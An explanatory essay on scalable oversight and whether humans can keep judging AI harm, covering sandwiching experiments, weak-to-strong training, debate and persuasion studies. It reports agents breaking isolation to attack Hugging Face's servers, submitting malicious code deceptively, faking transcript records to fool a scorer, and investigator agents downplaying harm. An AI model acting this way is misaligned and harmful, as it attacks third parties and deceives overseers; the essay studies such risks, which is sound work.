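*Sandwiching* tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The model is more capable than laypeople but less capable than experts. The laypeople try to get the model to do a task reliably, using any method that doesn't rely on the experts' help or writing. The experts then check the result. If they find mistakes, the researchers revise the method and start again, hoping to find one that would work when no expert exists.

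*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind at Anthropic, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that was often wrong. One group answered specialized exam questions, while the other had five minutes to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words.

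| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individuals closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the reading task. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic, and to restart the conversation and ask again when an answer seemed doubtful.

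The results are encouraging, but only four people did each task, each answering 100 questions with the model and 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer from each group because both did better without help than the model did. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, feedback that real supervisors of a more knowledgeable model wouldn't have. No experts took part, since the questions already had answer keys, and nobody trained a model on the participants' answers.

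The participants' overconfidence is the most worrying result for judging harm. Their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but about 16 of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they couldn't check them. A chatbot that left out the advice about emergency care might also assure a lay labeler that its answer was complete.

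Unlike weak-to-strong training, sandwiching uses the model to help people produce better labels, and the two could be combined. One sandwiching method is *debate*, in which a model argues for and against an answer and a person decides. One side could point out that a two-month-old with a fever needs a doctor. A layperson would then only have to judge that claim, which is easier than noticing that the answer left it out.

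Later work has extended the idea to tasks without multiple-choice answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who can't fully specify or check a piece of software guide a model toward what they want, and experts evaluate how close the result comes. This setup is closer to real supervision, but its goal is to satisfy the user's intent, and a user who has never heard of a security flaw may have no preference about it.

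### A lay-to-expert experiment

A direct test of expert-only harms could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect patients' questions and chatbot answers. They include matched pairs in which one detail changes whether the answer is safe, such as the child's age in the fever example.
2. About 20 laypeople label each training answer as safe or harmful, without looking anything up. The strong student trains on their majority verdicts.
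3. At least five specialists label each test answer. They don't know who wrote it or what laypeople think of it.
4. A separate lay panel labels the same test answers, to find those on which laypeople and experts differ.
5. A ceiling model trains on expert labels for the training answers. The researchers also test the strong model before any training.

PGR should cover only the test answers on which the lay majority and the experts differ. Lay accuracy on these is 0% by definition, so PGR is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling model's. If the student flags 24 of 60 expert-only harms and the ceiling model flags 48, PGR is 0.50.

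That figure could still be misleading. If the strong model flagged 30 of the 60 before training, training on the lay labels made it worse, even though PGR is well above zero. The selection of answers can also inflate PGR. Some answers will be in this set because several laypeople made careless mistakes, which a student can correct without expertise. Requiring at least 16 of the 20 laypeople to agree would remove most of these answers.

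The student could also score well by flagging every medical answer, so the experiment needs benign answers that resemble the harmful ones. In the fever example, the student should flag the advice for the two-month-old and pass the same advice for the eight-year-old. The researchers can score it by the share of pairs in which it labels both answers correctly. A student that ignores the age will give both answers the same label and score 0%. One that flags each answer at random with probability r scores r(1 − r), which is never more than 25%.

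Laypeople may also make the opposite error and flag safe advice because it mentions a frightening side effect or a drug with a bad reputation. These false alarms deserve their own score, because a student that corrects them but misses the harms that only experts recognize would have a respectable combined PGR while being too permissive.

Three versions of the training data would help explain the result. One would include harms that only experts recognize, which laypeople had labeled "safe", another would leave them out, and a third would use labels from laypeople who could question a chatbot first. If the student caught the harms only in the second version, the wrong labels had probably taught it the narrower concept of harm. If it missed them in all three but the ceiling model caught them, lay supervision would seem inadequate even with a chatbot's help. If the ceiling model also missed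 them, the researchers could conclude little about lay labels and would need a more capable student.

### The closest existing work

No one seems to have published a weak-to-strong experiment that trains a model on lay labels of harm and tests it on expert ones. The closest experiment in a specialist subject is probably *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Expert labels for the steps would have cost too much, so the team took a majority vote of automatic labels. Some came from language models that judged each step, and others from how often a model reached the right final answer from that step.

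The experiment concerns correctness, not harm. Its automatic labelers also differed from laypeople because they used the correct final answer, which someone judging an unfamiliar medical answer wouldn't have.

Chan and colleagues' main method would also be risky for expert-only harms. It treats a label as more reliable when labelers agree on it and on similar steps. Agreement is one minus the variance of the labels, so it is highest, at 1, when every labeler gives the same verdict. If 20 laypeople all called the advice for the two-month-old safe, and did the same for similar advice, the method would count these wrong labels among the most reliable.

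*First, do NOHARM* (2025) already provides suitable expert labels. It has 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants across ten specialties. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, made 12,747 annotations of whether actions would benefit or harm the patient. The variants could supply matched pairs if some turn a safe action into a harmful one.

The main difficulty is that the cases are consultations between physicians, so many laypeople wouldn't understand them well enough to label them meaningfully. General practitioners could label the cases instead. They would recognize most ordinary dangers but miss some that only a specialist knows, and the benchmark already compares AI systems with non-specialist physicians. The gap between labelers and experts would be narrower than with laypeople, so the experiment would need more cases on which the two groups differ. However,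 it would be closer to how a developer might hire people to judge medical answers.

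## Whether judging harm will outrun human competence

A specialist can catch a missing warning in advice about a feverish baby, even if most laypeople can't. But for some harms there may be no specialist to ask. An AI system could write more code than anyone can read, or take actions whose effects nobody can foresee, and people would still have to label the result safe or harmful.

### Forecast and verdict

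A judgment of harm has two parts. The *forecast* estimates what an output or action will cause, and the *verdict* rates how bad that would be. Let P(o | a) be the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and b(o) the badness of that outcome. The expected harm is then

H(a) = Σ P(o | a) · b(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

Suppose an AI agent proposes deleting a folder to free up disk space, and there is a 10% chance that the folder holds a clinic's only copy of its patient records. Nearly everyone would agree that losing the records is very bad. But a reviewer who shares that view may still wrongly label the deletion as acceptable, because they don't know what the folder contains and put the probability of losing the records near zero.

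Disputes over whether an assistant should discuss gun control are mostly about how bad the possible outcomes would be, while laypeople fall short of specialists mostly in judging how likely outcomes are. An AI system optimizing for approval could convince the judge that a likely outcome is unlikely or that a bad one isn't so bad.

### The case that people stay competent

Human interests largely determine what counts as harm. A more intelligent system might predict an action's consequences far better than we can, but if people fully understood an outcome and none of them minded it, it would be odd for the system to classify that outcome as harmful to them. On this view, people remain the final judges of harm however capable AI becomes. The argument is weaker for harm to animals and for interests that people misjudge, as users of an addictive product may misjudge theirs.

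People can also judge some harms with hardly any forecasting. A threat or a racist insult does much of its damage when someone reads it, so a person can usually recognize it on sight, though judging a reclaimed slur may require context that the text doesn't show.

Few researchers seem to defend this position outright. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, come close when they write that human feedback "is critical for aligning AI systems to human values". Their experiment at Google DeepMind also shows that people can improve the results of a more accurate model. On 1,918 AI-written sentences, a fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%. Using human labels for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

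However, needing people for a task doesn't mean they can do it well. Fact-checking also tests knowledge of the world, which is more like forecasting than making a judgment, and the model was already more accurate than people on most sentences.

### The case that they fall behind

Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. They argue that "humans will not be able to provide reliable supervision" on several questions, including "whether the code is safe or dangerous to execute". Ye and colleagues use the same example and call such supervision "impractical". Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that the human judge is "fast becoming the weak link" as AI outputs get longer and more complex.

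These claims are mainly about forecasting what an action will do. None of them implies that people would fail to see the harm in a wiped hospital database if someone showed it to them. The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, but the pessimistic one matters more in practice, because a label depends on both the forecast and the judgment of the outcome, and is only as good as the weaker of the two.

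People already have trouble checking records much shorter than a million lines. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who checked a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

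METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

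The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. A third mistake is more relevant to judging harm. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description. METR calls this behavior "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive", but the AI agent that summarized the episode didn't make clear that it was malicious. Another of the investigators' agents then suggested that the summary may have *overstated* the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the submission.

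People couldn't read the evidence in the time they had, but once they saw the relevant part, they judged it better than the models did. METR also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. This suggests that people lacked time more than ability, although the investigators found many of the messages hard to interpret even when they read them.

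We can't learn much from the incident about cases where harm is harder to judge. Breaking into a company's servers is plainly harmful, and the investigators had to reconstruct what the agents did and why, not assess the damage.

More reading time also wouldn't help if the records were false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or their output. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Better fakes could mislead a judge who read the whole transcript.

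### Persuasion that works on the judge

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI changes people's minds in the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

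The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

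This is a bad sign for forecasts. A judge who can't check a system's claims about what its code will do might accept them because there are so many. But the participants didn't judge whether anything was harmful. They weren't auditors looking for deception, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI. Opinions about policy also mix forecasts with verdicts, so we can't tell which of the two the AI changed. Hackenburg and colleagues mention persuasion of human auditors as a risk but didn't test it.

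The effect on opinions mostly faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That would do little to help a developer who had added the judge's label to the training data on the day of the conversation. Limiting how much a system can write to its judge might help more, though the experiments measured only persuasion, not whether people judged better.

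### Help from a model

One reply to the pessimists is that judges could use a model themselves, for example to critique the output. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses such critiques but warns that a judge who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model.

Shi and colleagues found signs of exactly this. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. They compared unaided judgments with two kinds of help:

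- **Candidate answers.** Anthropic's Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason.
- **Subtasks.** Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

The table shows how often the most common answer among three people was right, first without help and then with it.

| | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
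|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items that the model alone got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

The overall scores don't show most of the change. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Without its suggestions, people correctly answered items that Sonnet got wrong in 12.7% of all cases, but with them this fell to about 7.1% (0.347 × 0.206). People offset most of this loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right.

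The last row is the most important for judging harm. Unaided people did quite well, missing about 10% of the unsafe plans. They missed about 19% with candidate answers and about 15% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, which suggests the help made them more permissive.

Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On one dataset about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't prove the help caused the changes. They also selected tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and a more reliable assistant could do less damage.

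The kind of help matters too. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people relied too heavily on the model when they saw its verdict and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, and judged only the sentences the model was unsure about, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%, but this help also stopped working as people gained practice.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall benefit from two simple kinds of help, although showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* similarly found that a new interface helped people find errors faster and with more confidence, but did not make them meaningfully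 more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy fails when the model is wrong and no person knows the answer.

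### Debate

Debate gives the judge two opposed models instead of one adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known facts about science and technology. The 507 human judges in their experiments had to choose between a true and a false statement. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). When groups of judges combined their answers by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

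The improvement is large, but guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, more than four in ten judges still chose the false statement.

A debater can point out a harm that the judge would have missed, as in the fever example. This works less well when the harm comes from thousands of lines of code acting together, because the judge then has to trust a long chain of claims. Some evidence also suggests that debate gets less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but all the success rates fell as the supervised system became stronger.

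### Judging outcomes after the fact

Developers could also let the action happen, perhaps in a simulation, and ask people to judge the result. People would then not have to predict the result, only judge it, which is the part they are best at. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) used this approach to compare repairs. Thirty people read about harm an agent had already caused, such as sending a spam email, then watched videos of two agents trying to undo it and chose the better attempt.

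The researchers described the harm to these participants, so they didn't have to discover it themselves. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much work discovering harm can take, even after an attack is over. Some harms also take years to appear, and others are irreversible, so developers can use late labels to train the next model, but too late to protect the people already affected.

Rare harms are easy to miss in a simulation. If a program does serious damage in one of every 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it. A capable system might also detect the simulation and behave differently.

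### From small models to people

With weak-to-strong training, the student might forecast harm better than the people who label its data. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user wanted. Such a model could also have some idea whether the code is dangerous.

The experiments support this hope only if a small model is a good stand-in for a person, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. Sonnet and Gemini are both large models, so this doesn't directly compare people with the tiny labelers in most experiments. But it suggests that results with model labelers may not carry over to human labels, especially since a student trained on human text may copy human mistakes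 more easily.

Weaker models also respond differently to help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In most settings, AI judges did not show gains comparable to people's. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, after debates on COVID-19 claims, models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, and human judges 70.1%. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether people or models judge better, but neither gives much reason to use a model's response to debate to predict a person's.

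When a student model outperforms its GPT-2 labeler on toxic text, it may be reproducing human judgments from its pretraining data, and people need the least help with those judgments. The pretraining data contains no explanation of what a newly written million-line program will do, so success on toxic text is little evidence that weak labels can get a model to predict the program's behavior.

A closer test would use human labelers and harms that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so that a student wouldn't lose points for judging better than people do. Researchers could hide destructive behavior in long programs written after the student's pretraining, and give people too little time to read each program before labeling it. Running the programs would supply the gold labels. If the student caught sabotage its labelers had missed, and did so more often than before training, that would be evidence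 that human labels can draw out better forecasts than people can make. Because researchers would have to think of the sabotage themselves, the test could cover harms that people lack the time to find, but not harms that nobody would understand.
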